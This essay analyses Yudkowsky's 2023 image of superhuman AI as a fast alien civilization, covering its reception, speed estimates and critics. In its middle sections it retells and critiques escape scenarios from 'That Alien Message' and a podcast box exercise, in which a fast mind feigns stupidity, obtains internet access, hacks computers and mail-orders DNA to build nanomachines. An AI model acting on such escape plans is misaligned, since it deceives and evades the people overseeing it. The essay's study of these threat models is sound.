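# Yudkowsky's image of superhuman AI as "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds"

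## The op-ed and the argument the sentence serves

On 29 March 2023, TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, an op-ed by Eliezer Yudkowsky that called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to training the largest AI systems. Yudkowsky (2023) argued that a superhuman AI, or superintelligence, meaning one that outperforms the best humans at essentially every mental task, would most likely kill everyone on Earth if built under present conditions. To help readers picture a hostile one, he told them to imagine "an entire alien civilization, thinking at millions of times human speeds", confined at first to computers, in a world whose inhabitants look stupid and slow to it. That sentence (the image, for short) makes several separate claims in about thirty words, and people who write about AI risk have kept returning to it.

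Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who in 2023 led research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. He had worked since 2001 on alignment, the problem of making a very capable AI pursue what people want. He and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director at the time of the op-ed, later made the case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

### The letter he would not sign

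Yudkowsky was answering the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, while other AI development continued. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors, so that systems following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

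The signatories included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, along with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. By early May the institute counted 27,565 signatures. Soares signed too, so Yudkowsky's refusal was his own and not MIRI's. (The institute's copy bears the date 22 March, although Yudkowsky wrote on the 29th of a letter "published today".)

Yudkowsky praised the people who signed the letter and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing, but he thought they understated the danger and asked for too little. He was concerned with what happens once AI becomes smarter than people, rather than with the "human-competitive" AI they had written about, and he thought a lab might cross that line without noticing. The field had taken more than sixty years to reach its present abilities, and he thought making superhuman AI safe, in the minimal sense of not killing everyone, could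 easily take half that long, far more than six months. He didn't expect a second attempt, because nobody would survive the first failure to learn from it.

The letter and the op-ed differ more in their demands than in their fears. The signatories had already asked whether people should develop "nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us", which includes both the number and the intelligence in Yudkowsky's image. Yudkowsky added the enormous speed and replaced "might" with a flat prediction.

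### From indifference to total loss

The case for that prediction takes up six short paragraphs of a long piece. The image comes in the fifth and depends on the ones before it.

Yudkowsky begins with how developers would build superhuman AI. He allows that people could in principle survive making something much smarter than themselves, given precision, preparation and new scientific insight. He sees none of these in current practice, and he doubts that safety is possible for systems made of "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", his description of the neural networks behind modern AI. He says engineers might one day be able to make an AI care about people and other sentient life, but they do not currently know how.

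The resulting AI does not care about people. In a line he puts in quotation marks, Yudkowsky says that the AI neither loves nor hates you, and "you are made of atoms it can use for something else". This is the op-ed's only link between an AI that is indifferent to people and one that acts against them. The fuller argument, which the literature calls instrumental convergence, holds that almost any goal gives an agent reason to gather resources and to stop others from interfering. Yudkowsky left it out, perhaps sensibly for a general magazine, but this leaves readers with only an aphorism to explain why an indifferent machine would bother with humanity.

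Grant the conflict, though, and he expects "a total loss". He offers three comparisons as "valid metaphors".

The most useful of the op-ed's comparisons is a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a program far stronger than any human player. The child can be certain of losing without knowing which move will do it. Critics who demand to know how a superhuman AI would win sometimes confuse predicting the result with predicting the method. But chess also makes the argument look stronger than it is. Both players start with the same pieces, the rules never change, and the whole board is visible, so greater skill leads almost directly to victory.

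In another comparison, the 11th century fights the 21st. People in both centuries have the same brains, but the 21st has a thousand more years of accumulated knowledge, and the industry and population that came with it. Then *Australopithecus*, a small-brained relative of modern humans that lived millions of years ago, fights *Homo sapiens*, and here the brains themselves differ.

The comparisons make it plausible that a big enough advantage in ability or knowledge decides a contest, but they leave open how an AI would enter the contest. Modern armies and modern humans come to these fights with hands, tools and supplies, while an AI in a data centre has none of its own.

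After giving the image, Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently intelligent AI "won't stay confined to computers for long". He sketches one way out, in which the AI emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, then uses the results to develop artificial life or molecular manufacturing, a proposed technology in which machines would build objects molecule by molecule. He concludes in the sixth paragraph that every human being, and all biological life on Earth, will die shortly after somebody builds a too-powerful AI.

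Even sympathetic readers tend to balk at the step from computers to physical power. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's later book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, under the same title and came away convinced that governments need to be far more cautious about AI. But at the part where the AI releases self-replicating nanotechnology, he still suspected "practical bottlenecks" that Yudkowsky and Soares had not fully accounted for.

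### What the image replaces, and what it claims

Yudkowsky introduces the image as a correction, telling readers not to think of a "lifeless book-smart thinker" that lives on the internet and sends people malicious emails. That picture is comfortable because it shows a single intellect, clever on paper and clumsy in practice, that can affect the world only through messages people can delete. The escape route he describes three sentences later also begins with an email, so his objection must be that people underrate the sender.

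The replacement makes four claims about that sender, and they need separate handling.

At a million times human speed, an AI would do about eleven and a half days' worth of human thinking in one second. It would do a thousand years' worth, the span from the 11th century to the 21st, in a little under nine hours. Yudkowsky wrote "millions", so one million is the low end of his claim. He gave no source for the speed in the op-ed.

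"Fast" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to serial speed or throughput. Serial speed is how fast one line of thought advances when each step must wait for the one before. Throughput is the total work all copies do per second. A million copies that each think at a human pace have a million times one person's throughput but only one person's serial speed. Together they could read a million books in the time a person needs for one, but they would still need a month for a proof with thirty day-long steps that each depend on the last. For today's language models, both quantities are usually measured in tokens per second, where a token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one. A civilization "thinking at millions of times human speeds" sounds like a claim about serial speed, which evidence about throughput alone wouldn't establish.

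"An entire alien civilization" implies many minds, or the equivalent of many, and suggests specialists, division of labour and a shared store of knowledge. Yudkowsky does not say whether he means many copies or a single system with the abilities of many. The first reading also assumes that the copies would cooperate.

"Alien" could mean that the AI did not come out of human evolution, that people would find its thinking unintelligible, or that it does not share human values. In the preceding paragraphs, Yudkowsky argues only for the last. The word also does not require the AI to have an inner life, despite the phrase "from its perspective", since he says elsewhere in the op-ed that none of the danger depends on whether AIs are conscious.

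And its confinement is temporary. All of this claim rests on the word "initially", with the DNA route as its support.

An AI could be fast but solitary, numerous but no faster than a person, or thoroughly alien but permanently confined to computers. Showing that one of the four claims is true therefore gives little support to the others. The adjectives "very slow" and "very stupid" add less than they seem to, because calling humans slow restates the claim about the AI's speed and calling them stupid repeats that the AI is superhuman.

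The image gives no reason to think the civilization would be an enemy. Yudkowsky asks readers to visualize "a hostile superhuman AI", so they have accepted the hostility before the aliens appear. His case for it is in the earlier paragraphs, about an AI that does not care about people and could use their atoms for something else. If those paragraphs are wrong, the image describes a powerful neighbour of unknown intentions, which is still alarming but is a different prediction. "Hostile" is also a slightly awkward word, since an AI that does not hate anybody is not hostile in the everyday sense. "Opposed", which he uses one paragraph earlier, fits his argument better.

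He had worked with similar material before, in the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, with humanity cast as the fast thinkers.

### What people quoted instead

Few press reports in the spring of 2023 mentioned the image. Reporters more often quoted a later passage, where Yudkowsky explained how to enforce a ban. He wanted governments to track all sales of GPUs, the chips used to train AI systems. He also wanted them to cap the computing power anyone may use for training and to lower the cap as training methods improve, with no exemption for militaries. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He added that nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" if that is what it takes to reduce the risk of large training runs.

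Futurism pointed readers to the airstrike line and quoted only the word "hostile" from the passage about aliens. Bhaimiya's Business Insider article, *An AI researcher who has been warning about the technology for over 20 years*, quoted the airstrike line together with the prediction that everyone will die. The forum posts that excerpted the op-ed for people already worried about AI also mostly quoted the policy passages.

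The op-ed came up at the White House press briefing on 30 March. According to Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*, its correspondent Peter Doocy read out the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed, remarked on his delivery, and said that the administration had "a comprehensive process in place". Doocy also asked whether President Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, a question Yudkowsky had explicitly set aside as irrelevant to the danger. Asher (2023) mentioned the laughter in the headline of his report for The Independent, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks…*.

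One exception was a report that circulated through Glenn Beck's website, which quoted the image right after the chess comparison. But the writer explained it incorrectly, saying that Yudkowsky wanted readers to imagine AI as not contained within the internet, when in the image the AI starts out confined.

The loudest argument online was about whether Yudkowsky had called for violence, and he answered in two addenda. On 30 March he wrote that every law and treaty ultimately rests on force, that honest writers admit this, and that lawful force differs from what people ordinarily mean by "violence". He had been open about the force his treaty might require so that critics could argue it wasn't worth it. On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear strikes. He wanted countries to accept the risk that a nuclear power might retaliate if they bombed its data centre with conventional weapons, and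 he still supported the taboo on using nuclear weapons first. He conceded that striking a country which had signed nothing would be extraordinary, cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor as a precedent, and said he did not expect anyone to adopt the plan. Both addenda concern enforcement and add nothing to the case that a superhuman AI would be hostile or would win.

Yudkowsky's critics mostly did not challenge his claim that humans would lose a conflict with a superhuman AI. The historian Niall Ferguson (2023) collected several of their replies in *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*. Matt Parlmer, who founded a machine-tool firm, called Yudkowsky and his allies "hardline anti-AI cultists" and said that a shutdown would deprive sick people of medical breakthroughs. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic said he had enjoyed making a children's book with GPT-4. The economist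 Tyler Cowen asked what a six-month pause on social media in 2006 would have taught anyone, and whether Chinese companies would observe a pause on AI. Cowen's questions are fair ones to ask about a moratorium, but they have no bearing on who would win such a conflict.

Ferguson quoted the extinction and "total loss" lines but not the image, and then made his own comparison to aliens. "We are building the aliens", he wrote, with Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* in mind, where civilizations destroy one another because none can trust the rest. Yudkowsky never invokes mutual suspicion as a motive. Unlike Yudkowsky's aliens, Ferguson's are language models trained to sound human, and their speed plays no part in his argument. He most feared that people would use them to tear their own societies apart.

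Some forum commenters objected more directly. They doubted that extra intelligence keeps bringing benefits as it grows, and asked what even a brilliant AI could do while it was short of computing power, data and robots.

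## Where "millions of times human speeds" comes from and whether it holds

Yudkowsky had used the millionfold figure for fifteen years before the op-ed. He calculated it in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008). The calculation appears close to the line about people being made of atoms and the scenario in which an AI escapes using mail-order DNA. Both are also in the op-ed, so Yudkowsky was almost certainly condensing those few pages.

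### A brain run a million times faster

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared the brain's signal speed and energy use with physical limits. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 150 metres a second, and light is two million times faster. Each operation at a synapse, the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). The Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, is 0.003 attojoules at room temperature. Yudkowsky described this gap as more than a millionfold, and his figures give a factor of five million.

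The energy comparison matters because a brain that ran a million times faster would give off a million times the heat if each operation used the same energy. If each operation used a millionth of the energy, the heat would stay the same. Yudkowsky concluded that a brain a million times faster than ours is physically possible without shrinking it, cooling it, or using quantum computing or reversible computing, which avoids the limit by not erasing information.

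Yudkowsky's numbers are correct, but they leave little margin. At a millionth of the present energy, each synaptic operation would use 0.015 attojoules, enough to erase about five bits. If an operation has to erase more than that, a brain running a million times faster would need more power than the original.

Yudkowsky was also describing a sped-up human mind, which is less capable than the superhuman AI in the op-ed. He borrowed this distinction from the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who called such minds only weakly superhuman and asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

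For a mind running at a million times human speed, a subjective year (a year as that mind experiences it) passes in about 32 seconds. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the same factor in his book *Superintelligence*, in a passage that a blog reprinted as *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024). Bostrom also imagined a mind at 10,000 times human speed watching a dropped teacup fall for several hours. Several hours is a little too long for a one-metre fall, which takes just under half a second and would feel like an hour and a quarter to that mind.

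### The ten-thousandfold version

Yudkowsky and Soares offered a more cautious calculation in 2025, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The page *How smart could a superintelligence get?* compares transistors, which switch billions of times a second, with neurons, the fastest of which fire only about a hundred times a second. At one billion switches a second, the raw ratio is ten million. Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message* implies a far larger factor than either calculation.

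Nobody should read the raw ratio as a speed of thought, since one flip of a transistor does much less than one firing of a neuron. Yudkowsky and Soares first consider a naive model in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and hard-wired circuits work out which neurons fire next. That machine would run at transistor speed, but they doubt it could do a brain's work. Real spikes differ in strength and shape, and a brain with fixed wiring could not learn. So they allow hundreds of transistors to represent each neuron's state, and they suppose that those transistors must change 1,000 times in a row for every spike. Only the changes that must happen in a row slow the machine down, because extra transistors working side by side add cost without adding delay. The formula is:

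speed-up factor = switches per second ÷ (spikes per second × serial switches per spike)

With their numbers, a billion divided by 100 × 1,000 gives 10,000. The same formula shows what the op-ed's figure requires.

| Speed-up factor | Outside time for one subjective year | Subjective time in one outside day | Serial switches per spike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000,000 | 3 seconds | 27,000 years | 1 |
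| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 2,700 years | 10 |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years | 1,000 |

"Millions" therefore requires roughly ten or fewer switches in series per spike, or thirty if transistors switch three billion times a second. Either way, the op-ed assumes that a machine can do a neuron's job in very few steps, while the supplement uses a number a hundred times larger to be safe. Even that number covers only the steps needed to pass a spike along, not those needed to decide whether a neuron should fire. The supplement says that scientists have no agreed figure for that decision, but that it would be surprising if it took well over a thousand switches in series. If it took another thousand, the speed advantage would drop to a factor of 5,000.

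Yudkowsky and Soares say they are illustrating what is physically possible, not predicting what it takes to simulate a neuron. The 2008 calculation is the same kind of illustration. But they also write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster on hardware that already existed in 2025, and that computers generally become faster than people soon after somebody learns to make them do the right kind of calculation, as pocket calculators did. This comes close to a forecast, which the switch-counting doesn't support. It leaves out how many transistors the machine would need, how it would move data between them and who would pay for the electricity. The op-ed goes further, because Yudkowsky presents the speed there as a feature of the AI people are about to build.

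Even 10,000 times human speed would be enormously fast. The thousand years that separate the two armies in the op-ed's comparison would take about five weeks at that speed, compared with nine hours at a million times human speed.

### What the brain gets for being slow

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who had worked on neuroscience, deep learning and GPU programming, thinks comparisons of this kind ignore what the brain gains by being slow. *Brain Efficiency* lists several measures of a thinking machine's performance, including energy per operation, use of space, and delay. The organisers of a later prize contest summarised his conclusion in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* as the claim that the brain sits at the frontier of speed, energy efficiency and memory bandwidth. At such a frontier, a designer can improve one quality only by giving up some of another. On this view,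 neurons are slow because slowness saves energy and lets the brain keep its memory at the synapses, where it computes. A chip therefore could not run a million times faster than the brain while matching it in every other respect.

Cannell used this argument against Yudkowsky in April 2023, in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and its sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*. To quantify the memory problem, he estimates in the sequel that the brain stores about 10 terabytes. A high-end GPU of the time held about 100 gigabytes and could do about 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, but only about 10^12 memory operations. A hundred of these GPUs could hold a brain-sized model. If each memory operation fetches one byte, each GPU needs a tenth of a second to read its share of the model once. A model that used all of its stored numbers at every step would therefore take ten steps a second,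 even though the chips' clocks tick more than a billion times a second.

Engineers could get around this by building a separate multiplier for every number the model stores, so that nothing has to be fetched. A commenter on the forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* considered a model with 175 billion weights, the numbers that training sets, and estimated that such a machine would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip in 2023. The commenter thought it might run one to two million times faster than the brain. But that speed estimate compares one tick of the chip's clock with one firing of a neuron, and a token would take far more than one tick because a language model passes it through dozens of layers in turn. The silicon estimate holds up better, though a human-level mind might need many more weights and therefore more silicon.

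Cannell had once accepted the millionfold figure himself. In an older post, *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, he supposed that brain-like circuits could compute a thought in about a thousand clock cycles, which gave a subjective year every thirty seconds. If a human thought takes a second, or a hundred successive spikes, that is ten cycles per spike, as the table above requires. He was imagining specialised brain-like hardware, but by 2023 he was arguing about the ordinary GPUs an AI could get within weeks.

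Readers of the 2023 posts mostly replied that an AI needn't fit in a skull. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where Cannell posted, answered that a superintelligence would "make a brain the size of a factory". Another commenter pointed out that Cannell's conclusion about speed held only for equivalent hardware, and recalled an earlier exchange about birds and jets. A bird may well fly further per calorie, but a jet has a higher top speed and carries passengers. According to that commenter, Cannell had conceded that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level AI, but expected it to become a larger share of the cost.

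This reply is strong on power consumption. Cannell's sequel puts the brain's power use at 10 watts, so a machine that used as much energy per operation as the brain and ran a million times faster would draw 10 megawatts, which a data centre can supply.

Size is a harder problem, because signals take longer to cross a bigger machine. A signal in the fastest nerve fibres crosses a 15-centimetre brain in about a thousandth of a second. To keep the same coordination a million times faster, a machine would have to get signals across in a billionth of a second, and light travels only 30 centimetres in that time. Many nerve fibres are much slower, around a metre a second, and matching those instead would raise the limit to some tens of metres. A factory-sized brain can certainly do more thinking than a human one, but at a millionfold speed-up its distant parts would have to work more independently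 than the parts of a human brain do. At a speed-up of 10,000, the distances could be a hundred times longer, which largely removes the problem.

### Is the brain near the limit?

Much of the debate that followed was about heat. In a 2021 passage that Cannell quotes, Yudkowsky wrote that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows, because it must pump thousands of ions back across the cell membrane after each spike. Cannell replied that this was the wrong comparison, because the Landauer limit applies to erasing a single bit, whereas a synapse performs something closer to an analogue multiplication, and wiring uses energy too. By his figures, cutting the energy of each synaptic operation by a factor of a million would leave about one electronvolt, too little to perform the operation reliably.

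The disagreement is about how much a synapse computes. Cannell held that an analogue multiplication at eight-bit precision takes about 100,000 charge carriers. At one electronvolt each, they would use 16,000 attojoules, almost exactly the figure for a synapse in Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, and the brain would be close to optimal. But if a synapse needs only a few bits of precision, or if a digital circuit can get the same result with far fewer carriers, most of that energy is wasted. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a physics-based reply published within days, supported Yudkowsky's position. The prize contest rewarded useful contributions to the argument and did not rule on who had won it.

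This dispute matters less to the speed claim than the heated exchange suggests. In 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a brain that runs as fast as light-speed signals permit and no hotter than a human head. If Cannell is right about synapses, that brain is impossible with conventional computing, but a version that draws 10 megawatts is still possible.

### How fast today's models run

To compare people with language models, Cannell also estimated that neurons firing about 100 times a second support roughly 10 tokens of thought a second, or 10 billion in a lifetime of about thirty years. This loose estimate may be high, since measurements of human behaviour are near 10 bits a second, which is only a couple of tokens of ordinary English.

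A language model writes its tokens in sequence, because each depends on the ones before. To produce one, the chips must normally read through the weights the model is using, which took around 20 milliseconds for a large model on hardware of the H100's generation. That makes 50 tokens a second in a single stream, five times Cannell's figure for a human. In August 2025 Cerebras, which makes specialised chips, advertised about 3,000 tokens a second for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, or 300 times the human rate. A model would have to write 100,000 tokens a second to match the supplement's factor of 10,000, and 10 million a second to match the op-ed's million. At 10 million, each token would take 100 nanoseconds, about as long as an ordinary computer takes to fetch a single item from main memory.

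A chip's total throughput can be much higher than the speed each user sees. Each time it reads through the weights, it can apply them to a hundred users' requests, producing 5,000 tokens a second in total while each user still sees 50. Training is even more parallel. Cannell thought GPT-4 might have learned from a thousand human lifetimes of text. If its training took three months, the system as a whole processed text at more than 100,000 times the human pace he assumed, although no single line of thought inside it ran anywhere near that fast.

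Adding GPUs would also allow more brains to run without making any one of them faster. In a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith gave a median guess of about 10^15 operations a second for running one type of brain model. One high-end GPU does that much arithmetic, and Cannell estimated in 2023 that fewer than a million such chips existed.

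For some work the distinction hardly matters. Yudkowsky likes the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that surpassed all human knowledge of Go after about a day of playing against itself. Cannell replied that it had 5,000 specialised chips and played far more games than any human could in a lifetime, without learning more from each game than a person would. Both are right, because thousands of games can run side by side, and that throughput was enough to surpass centuries of human study in a day. Go suits this method unusually well because its rules are known exactly and a computer can simulate a whole game in an instant. Physical experiments can't be sped up in the same way.

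Even a single-stream rate is a poor measure of thinking speed, because the amount of computing behind each token depends on the model. Gpt-oss-120b is fast partly because it uses only about 5 billion of its roughly 120 billion weights for each token. A small model can write faster than a large one and still take longer to solve a problem, or never solve it. Models that reason at length may use thousands of tokens on something a person sees at a glance, but they may also answer in one token a question that would take a person an hour with reference books. A fairer test would give a person and a model the same problem, require the same quality of answer, and time them both, including failed attempts. The ratio of their times would vary by task, whereas Yudkowsky's image uses a single number for all tasks.

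## How fast thinking is supposed to become physical power

An AI that thinks a million times faster than people still needs a way to act on the physical world. In the op-ed, Yudkowsky describes it as "initially" confined to computers and devotes one sentence to how it gets out. He had worked out such an escape fifteen years earlier, in a short story where people are the ones inside the computer.

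### One bit a second

In *That Alien Message*, people have an average IQ of 140, and one in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night, stars all over the galaxy begin to brighten or dim, timed so that people on Earth see one star change each second. Each change, brighter or dimmer, is one bit. The bits form a half-megabyte picture, which takes about a month and a half to arrive. The next picture starts ten years later.

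People develop theories while they wait for the next picture. One group of theorists decides that the first picture is a flat projection of objects in a five-dimensional space. Another thinks it encodes a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that change according to fixed rules. The second picture rules out the automaton theory, the third shows how the objects accelerate, and by the fifth the physicists know what they will see. Over the following millennia they realise that they are watching a video. Tentacled creatures who are not very bright are trying to teach them the word "rock", and our universe is a simulation on the creatures' computer.

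It looks dangerous for such dull creatures to have so much power, so humanity plans its escape. People pretend to be stupid, persuade the creatures to give them internet access, break into computers and read physics papers. They spend about a century on the creatures' version of protein folding, the problem of predicting what shape a protein will take. Then they send orders to laboratories and pay an unsuspecting person to mix what arrives in the mail. The mixture assembles itself into tiny machines, which build better machines.

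All of this takes three of the creatures' days and half a billion human years, a speed-up factor of about 61 billion, or 61,000 times the low end of the op-ed's "millions". The ten human years between video frames last about five thousandths of a second for the creatures, so their video runs at roughly 200 frames a second. While the stars flicker, the link carries 61 billion bits in each second of the creatures' time, which people receive at about one bit per second.

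At a millionfold speed-up, half a billion years of thought would take five centuries of outside time, so the story doesn't literally describe the op-ed's AI. But the plot would still work with far less thinking time. Three days at that speed would give 8,200 years of thought, longer than written history, and the century of work on proteins would take 53 minutes. At the more cautious factor of 10,000, that century would take between three and four days.

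In the story, serial speed matters much more than the number of people thinking. Most of humanity lies frozen while a crew of nine geniuses runs the Earth. Nine people working for half a billion years put in 4.5 billion person-years. The world's present population of eight billion puts in as much work in about seven months, but it could not finish the same job in that time because the steps have to be done in order.

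A 2024 animated version, written by Arthur Frost and reviewed by Yudkowsky, divides the time differently. In it, the people do a million years of learning and planning in about three hours of the creatures' time, and the laboratory then takes three more days to produce the proteins. The laboratory work takes about twenty times as long as the thinking, even though the film was made to show the power of speed.

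One viewer objected that the people in the story have a whole universe to compute and experiment with, while an AI has only what its owners give it. The creatures have also never met anything like humanity, whereas people will have years of experience with weaker AIs before they face a superhuman one. Both differences make escape look easier than it would be for an AI.

### The listener in the box

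Yudkowsky tried a simpler version on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2023. He asked Fridman to imagine being the fast mind, shut in a box in a world of slow aliens, and to say what he would do.

In the op-ed, the reader is one of the slow creatures. Reversing the roles, so that the listener is the one in the box, is meant to change what people look for. People who ask what a boxed machine could do to them tend to go through the powers machines already have and find few that worry them. If they have to escape the box themselves, with two months to think during every five-second pause in the conversation, they start looking for ways out. Any plan they come up with also requires no superhuman insight, because they have only ordinary human intelligence.

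Fridman kept straying from the exercise and Yudkowsky kept steering him back, which some listeners found painful. One of them asked why software with no natural lifespan would be impatient with slow aliens. It wouldn't have to be impatient to want to leave. The people in the animation want to leave because the creatures could switch off their universe, and an endlessly patient mind would have the same reason.

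However, thinking of an escape plan doesn't show that it would work, and nobody in the exercise plays the aliens and responds to the plan. Some listeners also complained that the exercise assumes the prisoner and the jailers are alien to each other.

### From a message to a machine

The op-ed's mail-order DNA route is a small-scale example of the final step, turning information into matter. Its appeal is that companies already sell this service. An AI that can send a file and pay a bill doesn't need hands, because the laboratory does the physical work and the proteins then fold on their own.

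The last step, molecular manufacturing, matters because it would let the AI act without waiting for people. Until then, however fast it thinks, it depends on people to open emails and deliver parcels. Once it has small, fast machines that build other machines, it can begin to act at a speed closer to that of its thinking. At this point in *That Alien Message*, the narrator says that humanity could "finally begin to do things at a reasonable speed".

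Getting a message out is the easy part. Many current AI systems are not confined to begin with, because their makers give them internet access.

Designing the molecules is much harder. The AI would have to predict from inside a computer how new molecules will behave in a stranger's laboratory, and those molecules would have to build something more capable than themselves. It would also have to succeed within a few tries, since each failed order would waste days and might attract attention.

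Since 2008, DeepMind's AlphaFold program has solved part of the prediction problem. It now predicts the shapes of most natural proteins well, the sort of problem that took the people in the story a century. But AlphaFold learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that experimenters had measured over half a century, so it is good evidence that a machine can learn a great deal from existing measurements, but not that it could have managed without them.

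### Waiting for the experiment

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired, made the main objection in *Thinkism*, an essay published on his blog, The Technium, in 2008, the same year as the story. He quoted an older version of the scenario, in which an AI solves protein folding in a few hours, emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories and has nanotechnology two days later. Kelly predicted that "not much" would happen the day after a smarter-than-human AI appeared.

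Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems "thinkism." He argued that nobody can find out how cells age by reading every paper on the subject, because the necessary measurements have not been made yet. Physicists, however clever, will learn nothing new about particles without a collider. An AI could run simulations very quickly, but somebody must still check them against real cells, which do not age any faster. Kelly accepted that such an AI would speed up science, but doubted that the results would be instant.

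Suppose a team needs ten years to develop a device and spends one of them waiting for experiments. A mind 10,000 times faster would do the nine years of thinking in eight hours, and a mind a million times faster would do it in five minutes. If both minds need the same experiments as the team, both would still take just over a year, so the difference between the op-ed's speed and the more cautious one hardly matters.

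Kelly picked examples that suit his argument, though. Ageing takes decades to observe, but many chemical reactions finish in seconds, and an AI wouldn't need to cure death to win a conflict. He also failed to distinguish between a lack of data and a failure to understand data that already exist.

### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky answers that people learn very little from what they see. He claims in the story that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, "under direct consideration" by the third frame.

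In April 2023 a computational physicist who writes as titotal examined this claim in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* The first few video frames would teach a mind a lot, including that objects exist, space has three dimensions and things accelerate, but each later frame would add less. Two apples falling side by side drop at the same rate without drifting together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. The apples do attract each other, with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, but a gentle breeze pushes billions of times harder. To measure such a force in the 18th century, Henry Cavendish had to build a delicate balance with a 160-kilogram ball and shield it from draughts.

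To explain the fall by Newton's law, the mind would have to assume an unseen object about 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in view. A constant downward push would explain the same pictures more simply. titotal also tricked readers by using computer graphics for the essay's pictures of the apple and the grass. The software that made them contained neither Newton's gravity nor Einstein's.

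Yudkowsky had anticipated part of this. He agrees that data limit what anyone can deduce, since one bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities. But he thinks the limit is far above anything people achieve. His standard is Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs every computable explanation by its simplicity and would need infinite computing power. Such a method could deduce a lot from a few pictures. A frame in his story holds four million bits, and one of titotal's readers guessed that the equations of general relativity would fit in under 8,000 bits (a kilobyte).

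But a theory of the pictures also has to explain the camera, the planet and the apple, which are far more complicated than the law of gravity. Most of the bits in the pictures are also irrelevant. titotal compares this to a 400-megapixel camera with its lens cap on, which is no better than a toy camera.

As worded, Yudkowsky's claim holds in a weak sense. A mind that had explored enough mathematics might well have general relativity among its hypotheses, and he never said it would rank first. But nobody can build a machine based on a hypothesis they can't tell apart from a thousand others, and the op-ed's argument depends on an AI that can build things.

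The apple is also the wrong test for a real AI, as titotal conceded, because a real AI would start with a library. The people in Yudkowsky's story also have one by the time they escape. They read the creatures' physics papers and learn "far more from their experiments than they had". His argument therefore depends less on webcams than on how much undiscovered knowledge remains in data that people have already collected.

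### What Einstein had to go on

Einstein is the best example for Yudkowsky's side. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that Einstein had too little experimental data to find general relativity by spotting patterns, so he had to leap to new premises and work out what followed. If so, one human brain got from very little evidence to a correct and very surprising theory, and a better mind might do this routinely.

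But Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, uses the example to argue that today's language models have no mechanism for coming up with Einstein's assumptions. He thinks they could do the deductions if somebody gave them the assumptions.

Some researchers have tried to test this directly by training models only on old texts. Zhang (张, 2026) describes several attempts in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve an 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthrough?"). Michael Hla trained a model on writing from before 1900 and described to it the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal, hoping it would arrive at quantum theory. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the right idea, but it mostly imitated the style of old physics. Nick Levine and colleagues trained a model on texts from before 1930 and found that it could sometimes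 answer questions about the 1950s, so later material had leaked into its training data.

In another experiment that Zhang reports, the economist and computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues trained a model on many simulated solar systems, all obeying Newton's law of gravity. Despite having plenty of data, the model produced a different wrong law for each system and did not find the one simple rule behind them all.

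These failures are weak evidence of what a superhuman AI could do, because models trained only on old books have far less to learn from than the leading models. But the failures do show that a model can learn to predict data well without finding the law behind the data, and Yudkowsky's argument requires an AI that can find the law.

### Mathematics and the laboratory in 2026

Thought alone should go furthest in mathematics, where nobody has to wait for cells to grow or chemicals to react. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to *New Math from OpenAI* by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints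 a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*.

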